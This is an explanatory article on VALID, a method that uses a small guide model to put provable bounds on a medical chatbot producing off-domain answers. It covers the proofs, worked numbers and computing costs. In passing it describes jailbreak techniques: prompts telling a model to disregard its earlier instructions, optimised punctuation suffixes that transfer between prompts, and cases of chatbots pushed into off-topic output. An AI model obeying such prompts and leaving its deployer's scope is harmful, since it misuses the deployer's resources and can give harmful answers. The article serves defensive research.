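# Using a small guide model to certify that a language model's answers stay within medicine

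## Why would anyone certify that a medical chatbot stays on medicine?

A medical chatbot is usually a general-purpose large language model that an operator has adapted to medicine through written instructions or further training. The model can still write code, love poems and legal advice, because its developers trained it on a large part of the web. Domain certification attempts to put a mathematical upper bound on the probability that such a system gives a particular answer outside its subject, whatever the user types. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, along with an algorithm, VALID, that produces the bound.

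Their opening example is a health advice chatbot of the kind that Britain's National Health Service might offer the public. A user asks for help committing tax fraud, and the chatbot declines. The user sends the same message again with a short string of odd punctuation at the end, and the chatbot agrees and starts on a five-point plan. The exchange is hypothetical, but researchers have found many altered prompts that work this way.

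### What the deployer stands to lose

One reason is financial. The organisation that offers the chatbot to the public (its deployer) pays for the computing time behind every answer, and anyone who can get the chatbot to leave its subject has free use of a capable general model. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Arvind and colleagues, 2024), the workshop version of the same paper, mentions a shopping chatbot that people used to write code. The same thing happened to the restaurant chain Chipotle in 2026. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) describes a LinkedIn post in which the company's customer-service agent answers coding questions. The article treats the incident as a minor embarrassment that would become serious only if it involved pricing, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. A health service's chatbot routinely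 gives answers that are close to regulated advice.

A chatbot that strays from its subject can also cause harm and bad publicity. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that the startup Sierra apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after someone persuaded a chatbot running on Sierra's software to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. Emde and colleagues cite a supermarket's meal planner that produced toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. The meal planner is an awkward example for their argument, because a check on subject matter alone might well accept instructions for making chlorine gas if they were written as a recipe.

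The remaining concern is that the law may require a deployer to validate its system. This gets less attention than the other concerns but is arguably the strongest one in medicine. Emde and colleagues consider validation challenging, if not impossible, for a model with no restriction on its domain. Clinicians can draw up a reasonable list of health questions and check the answers, but nobody can do the same for everything a general model might be asked to write.

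### Tokens, likelihoods and altered prompts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text such as words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the answer and repeats until it draws a special end token. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers.

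The likelihood of an answer is the probability that the model writes exactly that sequence of tokens. Suppose that the answer "Drink more water" takes three tokens, and that after some prompt the model gives "Drink" a probability of 0.2, then "more" 0.5, then "water" 0.6. The likelihood is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the model gives this answer about six times in a hundred (leaving the end token aside). In general, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $N_y$ tokens,

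$$L(y|x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N_y} l(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x),$$

where $l$ is the probability of the next token and $L$ stands for the large general model, the target model from here on.

These products shrink very quickly as answers get longer. An ordinary answer of thirty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a likelihood of about one in a billion. A figure like $10^{-10}$ for one exact answer is therefore not impressive in itself. It should be judged by how far it falls below the likelihood of the unguarded model giving the same answer.

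The user controls the prompt $x$, which appears in every factor of the product. An adversarial prompt is designed to raise the likelihood of an answer that the developers meant to suppress. The attacker fixes an unwanted answer $y$ and looks for the $x$ that maximizes $L(y|x)$. Some attackers write the prompt by hand, telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Others run a numerical search over strings of tokens, which can produce endings that look like random punctuation, or use a second program to reword the request until the model gives the unwanted answer. The numerical strings are especially troublesome because some of them work when attached to many different prompts, so one person can find a string and share it with others.

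### Testing a safeguard and certifying one

Developers already train models to refuse, and many deployers add a filter such as Llama Guard, a language model that sorts prompts and answers into categories of unsafe content. The evidence for such safeguards comes from running known attacks and counting how many get through. A good score on those attacks doesn't guarantee protection against new ones, and Emde and colleagues point out that attackers have got round many safeguards shortly after release. The project's web page, *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025), calls the result a "cat-and-mouse game".

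Certifying a safeguard means proving something in advance about every input in a stated class, so how useful a certificate is depends mostly on that class. Some earlier work on language models covers only prompts that differ from a given prompt by a few substituted tokens. Other guarantees are statistical. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that judge text, but only for a fixed distribution of prompts and a fixed text generator, system prompt and sampling method. The prompts can all be jailbreak attempts, as they are in one of the paper's datasets, but the certificate no longer holds if their distribution changes.

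*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) also relies on a sample. Its procedure generates a fixed pool of candidate instructions for a judging model and uses held-out examples to compute an upper confidence bound on the risk of each. It discards the candidates whose bound exceeds a target, then picks the remaining one that performs best on harmless requests.

Guarantees of this sort are useful for a service whose traffic next month will look like its traffic this month. An attacker can break that assumption, since he chooses his prompt after the safeguard has shipped. Emde and colleagues ask for a bound that holds for every possible sequence of tokens, including gibberish. In exchange, the bound covers only one exact answer at a time, not the general event that the chatbot goes off topic.

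### Deciding what to forbid

To bound the probability of an unwanted answer, one must first define which answers are unwanted. Emde and colleagues start from the set $\mathbb{S}$ of all token sequences of any length. The target domain $\mathbb{T}$ is the part of $\mathbb{S}$ that the deployer wants, such as every sentence that could sensibly occur in answering questions about health problems. Everything else is out-of-domain. Most out-of-domain sequences are meaningless strings that harm no one, so they certify only against a forbidden set $\mathbb{F}$ within that region.

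They advise the deployer to decide what belongs in $\mathbb{T}$ by its meaning. For $\mathbb{F}$, they suggest asking whether an adversary would have any motive to elicit the text, and whether the text could harm users, the deployer or third parties. A yes to either question is a reason to consider putting the text in the forbidden set.

Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone would try to extract an off-topic answer and whether it would do harm. They present these questions as practical guidance, not universal rules. A recipe for tax fraud gets a yes to both. "The sky is blue" written three times is also not medicine, but no attacker would bother to extract it and it would do no damage, so it need not be forbidden. A love poem harms no reader, but people often ask language models for poems, and a health service that supplied them would pay for the computing. A deployer may therefore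 reasonably forbid love poems. Because harm here includes computing costs, two hospitals with different budgets could draw the line in different places and both be right.

This leaves much to judgement, and the mathematics that follows doesn't reduce that, because a certificate holds only for the forbidden set that somebody chose.

### The two certificates

The basic unit is the atomic certificate, which concerns a single answer $y$. A model has an atomic certificate $\epsilon_y$ for that answer if

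$$\forall x \in \mathbb{S}: \quad L(y|x) \le \epsilon_y .$$

This means that no prompt can raise the probability of this exact answer above $\epsilon_y$. An attacker can still search for the best $x$, but there is a known limit to what that search can achieve. A useful system has large values of $\epsilon_y$ for medical answers, so that the limit does not interfere with the chatbot's proper work, and very small values for forbidden ones.

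A deployer will want one number for the whole forbidden set. The natural candidate is the probability of getting any forbidden answer at all, and in principle the atomic certificates supply a bound on it, because the probabilities of separate answers add up:

$$P(y \in \mathbb{F} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in \mathbb{F}} L(y|x) \le \sum_{y \in \mathbb{F}} \epsilon_y .$$

Nobody can compute this sum. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, and there is no precise description of $\mathbb{F}$ from which to list them. Emde and colleagues settle for the worst single case. A model has a domain certificate $\epsilon$ with respect to $\mathbb{F}$ if

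$$\forall x \in \mathbb{S},\ \forall y \in \mathbb{F}: \quad L(y|x) \le \epsilon ,$$

which is to say that $\epsilon$ is at least as large as every atomic certificate in the forbidden set. Since the set defies listing, they replace it in practice with a finite test set of out-of-domain answers and take the largest value found there.

The paper gives an example of how a deployer might pick $\epsilon$. A system that handles ten requests a second handles about 315 million a year. If the deployer accepts one out-of-domain answer from the test set per year, the probability per request can be at most about one in 315 million, or $3 \times 10^{-9}$, and the paper suggests certifying at roughly $10^{-9}$. This arithmetic is right for one particular answer. For a test set of a thousand answers, the guaranteed upper bound on the probability of producing any of them is up to a thousand times higher,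 so a deployer who wants to limit the chance of any forbidden answer needs a much smaller $\epsilon$ than the example implies.

Both definitions apply to any language model, and every model satisfies them trivially with $\epsilon = 1$. Emde and colleagues know of no better certificate for a general model on its own, so they build a certified system, $M$, from two models. The target model proposes an answer, and a much smaller guide model, $G$, scores it without seeing the prompt. The system releases the answer only if the likelihood the target model assigns it does not exceed the guide model's score by too much.

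### Where the method comes from

VALID combines two older lines of work. Comparing two likelihoods is a classical statistical test, which Neyman and Pearson analysed in 1933. Machine-learning researchers later used it to recognise inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. Low likelihood under a single model often fails to identify such inputs, because in several studies models gave unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

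*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) offers the explanation that an input's likelihood score can depend mostly on its background, meaning general statistical regularities, rather than on the part specific to the subject. The paper's remedy is to train a second model that captures mostly background and divide the first model's likelihood by the second's, so that the background cancels.

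In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019), Gangal, Arora and colleagues applied the likelihood ratio to sentences that users type into task-based dialogue systems, to their knowledge the first such use in natural language. They made their background model by training a small network on sentences in which they had swapped words at random. For a realistic test, they had annotators write about 4,500 out-of-domain sentences, such as "fix a pot of coffee". The ratio matched or beat the prevailing methods on all their datasets, and it separated in-domain from out-of-domain sentences much better than plain likelihood did. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) later removed the need for an artificial background model by comparing a large pretrained model with its own fine-tuned version.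 These methods classify text as familiar or unfamiliar, but they put no bound on a model's output.

The bound comes from copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the chance that a model reproduces a protected work $C$ from its training data. They compare the model $p$ with a "safe" model that never had access to $C$, and require for every output that

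$$p(y|x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(y|x).$$

If the safe model is very unlikely to produce the work, then $p$ is at most $2^k$ times as likely to produce it. A simple way to get safe models is to split the training data in two and train one model on each half, so that a work appearing in only one half is missing from one model's training data. The algorithm CP-k draws an output from $p$, accepts it if its log likelihood ratio against each safe model is at most $k$, and otherwise draws again.

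Emde and colleagues' method, VALID, uses this accept-or-redraw scheme but stops after a fixed number of tries and abstains if no output passes. Both changes matter for a chatbot under attack. CP-k keeps drawing until an output passes, and its guarantee weakens as the share of passing outputs falls. That share depends on the prompt, but no prompt can loosen VALID's bound in this way.

The other change is that the reference model no longer sees the prompt. In the copyright scheme the safe model does see it, so if a user writes "print the following text" and pastes in the protected work, the safe model will print it too. The guarantee then holds but gives no protection. Vyas and colleagues discuss this case and find it acceptable for copyright, much as no one blames a word processor for what people paste into it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy their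 definition and still enable verbatim copying, for instance over many prompts. Domain certification has a related gap, since its ceiling applies to each answer separately and does not cover a text that a user pieces together from several. For a medical chatbot, a reference model that reads the prompt would be a second model for the attacker to manipulate. The guide in VALID scores the answer alone, so no wording of the prompt can change the score of a given answer.

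## How does the guide model check an answer?

VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal) checks each complete answer before the user sees it by comparing the target model's likelihood for that answer with the guide model's score. No model has to classify the answer as medical or non-medical.

### One request, step by step

1. The user sends a prompt $x$, and the target model draws a complete answer $y$ from its distribution $L(\cdot|x)$.
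2. The system counts the answer's tokens, $N_y$, and computes the answer's likelihood under the target model, $L(y|x)$.
3. The guide model reads the answer alone, with nothing before it, and computes its own likelihood for the text, $G(y)$.
4. The system releases the answer if
$$\log \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le k N_y .$$
5. If the answer fails, the system discards it and the target model draws another from the same prompt. After $T$ failures the system abstains.

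The operator fixes the threshold $k$ and the number of tries $T$ in advance. The logarithms are base 2, so $k$ is measured in bits per token. An answer therefore passes if the target's geometric mean probability per token is at most $2^k$ times the guide's, or four times when $k = 2$.

The test needs the whole answer, so an operator who wants the guarantee can't show the user each word as the target model generates it.

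### Why the guide never receives the prompt

The guide reads only the answer, so $G(y)$ is a fixed number that the operator can compute before launch. If the guide also read the prompt, an attacker could raise its score for a forbidden text by pasting that text into the prompt, as he could with the safe model in the copyright scheme. A guide trained only on medicine might be bad at following instructions to repeat a text, but nobody could prove that for every prompt.

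Emde and colleagues explain the effect with the answer "The cow drinks milk" and three prompts. The first asks what a cow drinks, the second asks which animal drinks milk, and the third tells the model to repeat the sentence. They assume, plausibly, that the target model is most likely to give the answer when told to repeat it and least likely when asked which animal drinks milk. The guide's score is the same each time. So if the answer fails the test when the target model is asked what a cow drinks, it must also fail when the model is told to repeat it, because the model is then more likely to give it. The answer might pass when the model is asked which animal drinks milk, but only because the model is unlikely to give it there.

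If an attacker's prompt raises the answer's likelihood too far, the answer is now rejected, so the attacker needs a prompt that raises it to just under the limit. He has to find that limit without the guide's scores, because he sees only an answer or an abstention. Even if he finds it, he can do no better than the maximum the certificate already allows for.

An attacker can still influence the guide indirectly, by getting the target model to copy a string of his choosing into the answer. Emde and colleagues consider a prompt that asks the model to repeat some odd punctuation and then explain how to build a bomb. They think the punctuation is unlikely to raise the guide's score for the instructions that follow, because the guide wasn't trained on bomb-making instructions. The theorem below holds even if they are wrong, because an answer that includes the punctuation is a different answer with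 its own guide score and its own bound, although that bound could be looser than the one for the plain instructions.

The guide isn't given the prompt, so it can't check whether an answer fits the question. This is also why the threshold has to leave some room. "Take it with food" is a likely answer to a question about ibuprofen, but it is only one of a vast number of things a medical chatbot might say. Because the target model is given the question, even a good medical answer will usually be more likely under the target than under the guide. Part of the allowance $k$ covers this difference, and part covers the guide being a weaker model.

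### The bound and its proof

Write $M(y|x)$ for the probability that the certified system releases the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. The theorem of Emde and colleagues is that, for every prompt $x$,

$$M(y|x) \le 2^{kN_y} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

The proof is short. Fix an answer and a prompt, and begin with a single try. The target model proposes $y$ with probability $L(y|x)$. The test involves no chance, so for this prompt the answer either always passes or always fails. If it always fails, the system releases it with probability zero, which is below any bound. If it always passes, then the condition in step 4 holds, and rearranging that condition gives

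$$L(y|x) \le 2^{kN_y} G(y).$$

The system releases $y$ on this try exactly when the target model proposes it, so the probability of release is also at most $2^{kN_y} G(y)$.

When the system has $T$ tries, it can release $y$ on a later try only if all the earlier tries failed and the target model then proposes $y$. The chance of both happening is no greater than the chance of the proposal alone, which is again at most $2^{kN_y} G(y)$. Summing over the $T$ tries gives a bound of $T \cdot 2^{kN_y} G(y)$, which completes the proof.

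The prompt $x$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. The right-hand side is therefore an atomic certificate for $y$, and its largest value over the forbidden set is a domain certificate.

$L$ doesn't appear there either, so the operator can work out the bound for any text from the guide, $k$ and $T$ without running the target model. If the operator replaces the target with another model that uses the same tokens, every certificate stays the same, but the share of good answers that the system refuses may change a lot.

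The proof also doesn't depend on the quality of the guide. If the guide had learned nothing about medicine, the inequality would still be true, but the bound would be useless because the guide would score forbidden answers about as highly as medical ones. Training the guide makes $G(y)$ small for forbidden answers.

### The ideal generator that the guide approximates

Emde and colleagues arrive at the test by imagining a perfect generator of in-domain text, $\Omega$. It gives high likelihood to sentences in the target domain and a likelihood of exactly zero to every forbidden one. They then ask that the chatbot's answers stay close to those of $\Omega$, and they measure closeness with the Rényi divergence of order infinity:

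$$\Delta_\infty(P \parallel Q) = \log \sup_y \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} .$$

The divergence $\Delta_\infty(P \parallel Q)$ is the base-2 logarithm of the largest ratio between an output's probability under $P$ and its probability under $Q$. (If no single output attains the largest ratio, the supremum is the value that the ratios approach.) The requirement is that $\Delta_\infty(L(\cdot|x) \parallel \Omega) \le k$ for every prompt $x$, which means that $L(y|x) \le 2^k\,\Omega(y)$ for every answer $y$. Since $\Omega(y)$ is zero for a forbidden answer, a model that met the requirement could never produce one.

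The more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the log ratio over the outputs of $P$, so it can hide a rare but serious failure. If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer once in a million times and the reference model's likelihood for it is $10^{-40}$, the log ratio for that answer is about 113 bits. The maximum is therefore at least that large, but the answer adds only about 0.0001 bits to the average.

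Vyas and colleagues use the same maximum in their work on copyright, and *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* defines it as max KL divergence. Vyas and colleagues allow the permitted divergence to differ from one prompt to the next. Emde and colleagues compare the chatbot with the same fixed distribution over answers for every prompt.

$\Omega$ is unavailable, so the guide takes its place. A standard language model assigns every token a nonzero probability, so neither $G(y)$ nor the bound is ever exactly zero, but the bound can still become very small. In the medical experiment, the likelihood that the guide assigned to off-topic answers shrank roughly exponentially as the answers got longer.

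The target model on its own has no reason to stay close to the guide, and the rejection step forces the certified system to do so. Taking logarithms in the theorem gives

$$\log \frac{M(y|x)}{G(y)} \le kN_y + \log T .$$

The permitted gap grows with the length of the answer, so no single constant limits the divergence for answers of every length. If a chatbot caps the length of its answers, the formula at that maximum length gives a constant that applies to all of them.

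### A worked example

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with two invented answers, each 20 tokens long, using $k = 2$ and $T = 1$. The target model gives every token of both answers a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token of the medical answer a probability of 0.05 and each token of the off-topic answer 0.01.

| | Medical answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
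| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Log ratio per token | 1 bit | 3.32 bits |
| Result with $k = 2$ | released | rejected |
| Target's likelihood, $L(y \mid x)$ | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| Guide's score, $G(y)$ | $9.5 \times 10^{-27}$ | $10^{-40}$ |
| Bound for every prompt | $1.0 \times 10^{-14}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-28}$ |

The target model is equally likely to write the medical answer or the off-topic one, so its likelihood can't distinguish them. The guide assigns the medical answer half the target's likelihood per token, a difference of 1 bit, and the off-topic answer a tenth, a difference of $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. Only the medical answer is within the allowance of 2 bits.

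Since $2^k = 4$, the bound for each answer is four times the guide's probability per token, raised to the power 20. For the medical answer this is $0.2^{20}$, about $10^{-14}$, so another prompt could make the target up to a million times more likely to give the answer than it is now before the test began to reject it. For the off-topic answer the bound is $0.04^{20}$, about $10^{-28}$, which is some 90 million times smaller than the likelihood that the unguarded model gives the same answer after an ordinary prompt.

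The limit on the medical answer can also make the system reject a correct answer because the target model gives it too high a probability compared with the guide. If a user's question is so specific that the target model gives each token of the correct answer a probability of 0.3, the ratio to the guide's probability is 6, or 2.58 bits per token, and the system rejects the answer. A larger $k$ would make the system accept it but would also loosen every bound.

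An operator can also choose the bound first and solve for the threshold. Any $k$ up to about 5.15 guarantees that the system releases the off-topic answer in the table with probability at most $10^{-9}$. But if $k$ is above 3.32, that answer passes the test, so the system would release it whenever the target model proposed it. The certificate would still be true, because the target model proposes it with a probability of only $10^{-20}$. A threshold that meets a chosen certificate may therefore not be the one that best separates medical answers from other ones.

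### Why the threshold grows with length

The right-hand side of the test, $kN_y$, grows with the length of the answer. A flat limit would sort answers partly by length. Suppose the operator had used a limit of 40 bits per answer, which gives the same results as $k = 2$ when answers are 20 tokens long. The medical answer gains one bit per token, so it would fail if it were longer than 40 tokens. An off-topic answer gains 3.32 bits per token, so it would pass if it were 12 tokens or shorter.

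The log ratio grows with length because it is a sum over tokens. If the target gives each token $c$ times the probability that the guide does, the log ratio of an answer of $N_y$ tokens is $N_y \log c$. This rises linearly with length, steeply for off-topic text and gently for medical text, so a boundary that also rises with length can stay between the two lines. Emde and colleagues found the same pattern in answers generated by Llama-3-8B, where dividing the log ratio by length let one threshold separate the medical answers from the others. They suggest that a more flexible function of length, such as a polynomial fitted to data, might separate them better and would also yield certificates.

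Dividing by length doesn't remove length from the bound. If $\bar g$ is the guide's average probability per token, the logarithm of the bound is

$$N_y\,(k + \log \bar g) + \log T .$$

When the bracket is negative, each extra token tightens the bound. In the worked example, each token makes the bound 5 times smaller for the medical answer and 25 times smaller for the off-topic one. When the bracket is positive, the bound grows with length and no longer limits anything once it passes one. This is harmless for medical answers, which the operator wants to release anyway.

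The bound is weaker for short off-topic answers. With the same probabilities, an off-topic answer of three tokens has a bound of $6 \times 10^{-5}$. A domain certificate is the largest bound in the test set, so a few short answers can determine it. Emde and colleagues focus their medical analysis on answers of at least 10 tokens, but their reason is that very short answers are often ambiguous. For example, "10 million people every year" could come from a geography lesson or describe how common a disease is.

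The rule could also accept answers with some probability instead of giving a strict yes or no, as in the smooth version of the algorithm that Vyas and colleagues describe. In VALID, such a rule could release an answer over the limit with probability $2^{kN_y}G(y)/L(y|x)$, so that the chance of proposing and then releasing it equals the limit. Emde and colleagues note that a probabilistic rule would keep the bound and might sort answers better. It would also make an attacker's task simpler, because he would no longer have to keep the answer within the limit. Any prompt that pushed the answer past the limit would give him the full probability that the bound allows.

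### What extra tries do

For a given prompt, let $\phi$ be the chance that one try ends in rejection. Each try is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so the chance that all $T$ tries fail, and the system abstains, is

$$P(\text{abstain} \mid x) = \phi^T .$$

The expected number of tries follows from a similar argument. The system always makes the first try. It makes the second only if the first failed, which has probability $\phi$, the third only if the first two failed, which has probability $\phi^2$, and so on up to the limit. Adding these probabilities gives

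$$1 + \phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^{T-1} = \frac{1-\phi^T}{1-\phi} .$$

If $\phi = 1$, every term is one and the system always makes $T$ tries.

For a medical question with $\phi = 0.2$ and $T = 3$, the system abstains 0.8 per cent of the time and makes 1.24 tries on average. For an off-topic request with $\phi = 0.99$, it abstains 97 per cent of the time and makes 2.97 tries. So off-topic requests, which the operator least wants to serve, use the most computing each.

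The same sum gives the exact probability of release. For an answer that passes the test,

$$M(y|x) = L(y|x) \cdot \frac{1-\phi^T}{1-\phi},$$

and for an answer that fails it is zero. (The printed lemma in the paper states the condition for passing as $L(y|x) \le kG(y)$, but this is a slip for $2^{kN_y}G(y)$, which its proof uses.) The factor $T$ in the theorem is thus the largest value that the expected number of tries can take. An attacker could get close to it with a prompt after which nearly everything except the answer he wants fails the test. Without a limit on tries, as in CP-k, the factor would be $1/(1-\phi)$, which has no ceiling. Nobody can compute $\phi$ exactly, since that would require a sum over all possible answers, but an operator can estimate it for a particular prompt by drawing many answers and counting the rejections. The certificate itself doesn't need the estimate.

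Allowing more tries loosens the bound only slightly in theory. Going from one try to ten multiplies it by ten, which would move the bound for the off-topic answer in the example from about $10^{-28}$ to $10^{-27}$. In the medical experiment, five tries roughly halved the false rejection rate at thresholds above 2. The formula would give a much larger gain if every question had the same $\phi$. With $\phi = 0.2$, for example, five tries would cut refusals from 20 per cent to 0.03 per cent. The measured gain was smaller probably because rejections cluster on certain questions that the target model repeatedly fails to answer acceptably.

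The later method PRISM keeps this test and bound but changes how the guide is trained. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, its developers, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), advise setting $T$ as high as the acceptable delay allows, because they found that $T$ hardly affects the bound. This advice overlooks that more tries give an off-topic request more chances to produce an answer that passes. With $\phi = 0.99$, one try lets through 1 per cent of such requests and five tries let through almost 5 per cent. Each answer remains under its own bound, but users would see more off-topic answers in total.

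### Sampling settings

The proof assumes that $L(y|x)$ is the actual probability that the target model proposes $y$. The system must therefore compute it under the same settings it uses to sample the answer, a condition that is easy to break in practice.

Chatbot operators often change those settings. The temperature is a number that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each token is drawn, and a temperature below one makes likely tokens more likely. Top-k and top-p remove the least likely tokens and redistribute their probability among the rest. Suppose that at each step the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both numbers and rescales them to about 0.94 and 0.06. An answer made of 20 of the likelier tokens then has a probability of about 0.30, but the system would record about 0.012 if it scored the answer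 with the original probabilities. The answer could pass the test while being about 26 times more likely than its recorded probability, and the true probability of release could exceed the certificate by the same factor.

In their medical runs, Emde and colleagues set the temperature to 1 for both models and used neither top-k nor top-p, so the model's original probabilities are the right ones to use. In a small artificial task with sorted characters, they set the temperature to 0.2 for the target model and 0.7 for the guide. The temperatures can differ because the guide never draws an answer here, and the proof uses $G(y)$ only as a fixed positive number attached to each answer. This number doesn't have to be a probability, because the inequality holds for any positive score that depends only on the answer. For example, one of the guides that Zhang and colleagues test is a classifier that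 gives a single score to the whole answer.

At temperature zero, the target model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so that answer has a likelihood of 1. The test then checks only whether the guide's score for the answer reaches a minimum. An answer whose bound is below one can never appear, whatever the prompt, but a bound of one or more places no limit on an answer. Any filter that applies a fixed rule to the answer alone gives the same kind of all-or-nothing guarantee. With random sampling, VALID can also put a meaningful limit on answers that sometimes pass.

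### When the two models split text differently

A tokenizer is the software that cuts text into tokens. Tokenizers differ between model families, so "ibuprofen" might be one token in one family and three in another. The test compares both models' likelihoods for the same sequence and divides by the sequence's length, so it is simplest when the models use the same tokenizer.

Emde and colleagues used the Gemma 2 tokenizer for both models in their experiments on Shakespeare and on computer science news. They don't name the tokenizer for the medical experiment, but judging by the guide's size, it almost certainly shares its tokenizer with the Llama-3-8B target. The guide has the GPT-2 design with 12 layers and an embedding width of 768, which would give it about 124 million parameters with GPT-2's own vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They report 184 million. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens,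 the size Llama 3 uses, accounts for the difference, and the same calculation reproduces the sizes of the two smaller medical guides in the paper.

Zhang and colleagues don't discuss tokenizers. This matters little for their main guide, Llama-3.2-1B, which comes from the same family as the target and has the same vocabulary. But they also repeat part of the medical experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, which comes from another family and has a different tokenizer. They don't explain how they matched the two token sequences or which model's tokens they counted for $N_y$.

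When the guide and the target use different tokenizers, the natural solution is to turn the answer back into text and let the guide's tokenizer split it again. The proof still holds for each sequence of the target's tokens, but the certificate for a given sentence becomes weaker. The target can produce the same sentence from several token sequences, for example by writing a word in two pieces when a single token exists for it. With a shared tokenizer, each of these sequences has its own guide score, which is usually tiny for the unusual ones. When the guide splits the text again, every sequence gets the same score and its own allowance, so the bound for the sentence is the sum over all its sequences. Counting $N_y$ in the target's tokens weakens the bound further, because a sequence with more tokens gets a larger allowance. An implementer can avoid both problems by rejecting any answer whose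 tokens differ from the target tokenizer's standard split of the same text, which leaves one token sequence for each sentence.

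## Why is the checker a small model, and what does that cost?

VALID checks answers with a small guide model that takes much less compute to run than the target model. Asking the target to check its own answers would be simpler, since it can already tell medicine from tax law, but a prompt that got it to write about tax fraud might also get it to approve the result. The check would also mean running the most compute-intensive part of the system again. Emde and colleagues describe their guides as orders of magnitude smaller than their targets. In the medical experiment, the guide has 184 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the target, Llama-3-8B, has about 8 billion, or 44 times as many. The target is about 78 times as large as the guide in the Shakespeare experiment and about 24 times as large in the one on computer science news.

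The target still writes every answer, so the chatbot has the same medical knowledge as the target. The test also requires the probability that the target gave to each token it drew. The target computes these probabilities anyway, so an operator who runs it on local hardware can save them with little extra computation. An operator who rents a model through an interface that returns only text can't run the test. An interface that lists only the few most likely tokens at each step isn't enough either, because sampling sometimes picks a token that is not on the list. Estimating the missing probabilities with another model would invalidate the proof, which requires the target's real probabilities.

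Many recent models write long hidden reasoning before they answer, which neither the VALID paper nor the PRISM paper covers. The operator could treat the reasoning as part of the prompt and score only the final answer. The bound would still hold, because it holds for every prompt and therefore also on average over all the reasoning the model might write. But the reasoning often determines much of the answer's wording, so the target would give the answer a high probability, and the system would probably refuse more good answers.

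### What one check costs

A language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it processes. Long texts need some extra computation, but this estimate is close enough to compare models on short answers.

| Model | Parameters | Operations per token | Share of the target's | Memory at 16 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest medical guide in the VALID paper | 27 million | 0.05 billion | 0.3% | 0.05 GB |
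| Main medical guide in the VALID paper | 184 million | 0.37 billion | 2% | 0.37 GB |
| Qwen3-0.6B, a PRISM guide | 0.6 billion | 1.2 billion | 8% | 1.2 GB |
| Llama-3.2-1B, the main PRISM guide | 1.24 billion | 2.5 billion | 15% | 2.5 GB |
| Llama-3-8B, the target | 8.03 billion | 16 billion | 100% | 16 GB |

Going by their names, the smaller Llama model is an eighth the size of the larger one, but Llama-3.2-1B has almost a quarter more parameters than its name implies.

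These shares count only the computing for the answer. The target also processes the prompt, but the guide doesn't. For a 300-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the target processes 400 tokens and the guide 100, so the main VALID guide adds about 0.6 per cent to the computing and the 1B guide about 4 per cent. Including a patient's notes or a medical article in each prompt would lower the guide's share further.

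The guide adds even less to the waiting time, because it doesn't have to write anything. Suppose a processor can read 2 terabytes a second from its memory. The target writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read all 16 gigabytes of the target's parameters, which takes 8 milliseconds. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes at least 1.6 seconds. The guide receives the finished answer, so it can compute the probabilities of all 200 tokens in parallel while the processor reads the guide's 0.37 gigabytes of parameters once, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Other overheads will make the real figure several times higher, but no user would notice it.

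### Extra tries and waiting time

A rejected answer costs as much to write as an accepted one, so the extra tries can easily cost more than the guide. Take the cost of writing one answer as the unit and let $r$ be the cost of checking it, so that $r$ is about 0.02 for the main VALID guide and 0.15 for the 1B guide. With a high limit on tries, the expected number is close to $1/(1-\phi)$, where $\phi$ is again the chance that one try ends in rejection. The tries after the first then cost

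$$\frac{1}{1-\phi} - 1 = \frac{\phi}{1-\phi},$$

and all the checks together cost $r/(1-\phi)$. The extra tries are the larger expense whenever $\phi$ is greater than $r$. With the main VALID guide this happens once the system rejects more than about 2 per cent of answers, and with the 1B guide at about 15 per cent.

With a limit of five tries, a medical question with $\phi = 0.1$ takes 1.11 tries on average. The extra tries add 11 per cent to the computation needed to write one answer, and the checks add 2.5 per cent with the main VALID guide or 17 per cent with the 1B guide. An off-topic request with $\phi = 0.99$ takes 4.9 tries on average. The extra tries add 390 per cent, and the checks add 11 per cent or 75 per cent, respectively. A smaller guide would do little to reduce the computation for these extra tries. A better guide would help with medical questions if it caused fewer wrong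 refusals, but the operator wants the rejections for off-topic requests.

The wait is harder to avoid. Chatbots usually show each word as soon as the model produces it, so the user starts reading after a fraction of a second. With VALID, the user in the example above would see nothing for 1.6 seconds, or would wait 8 seconds for a refusal if all five tries failed. The operator could have the target write all five answers at the same time and release the first in order that passes. This would keep the certificate unchanged and cut the longest wait to little more than 1.6 seconds, but the target would then have to write five answers to every question, even when the first was fine.

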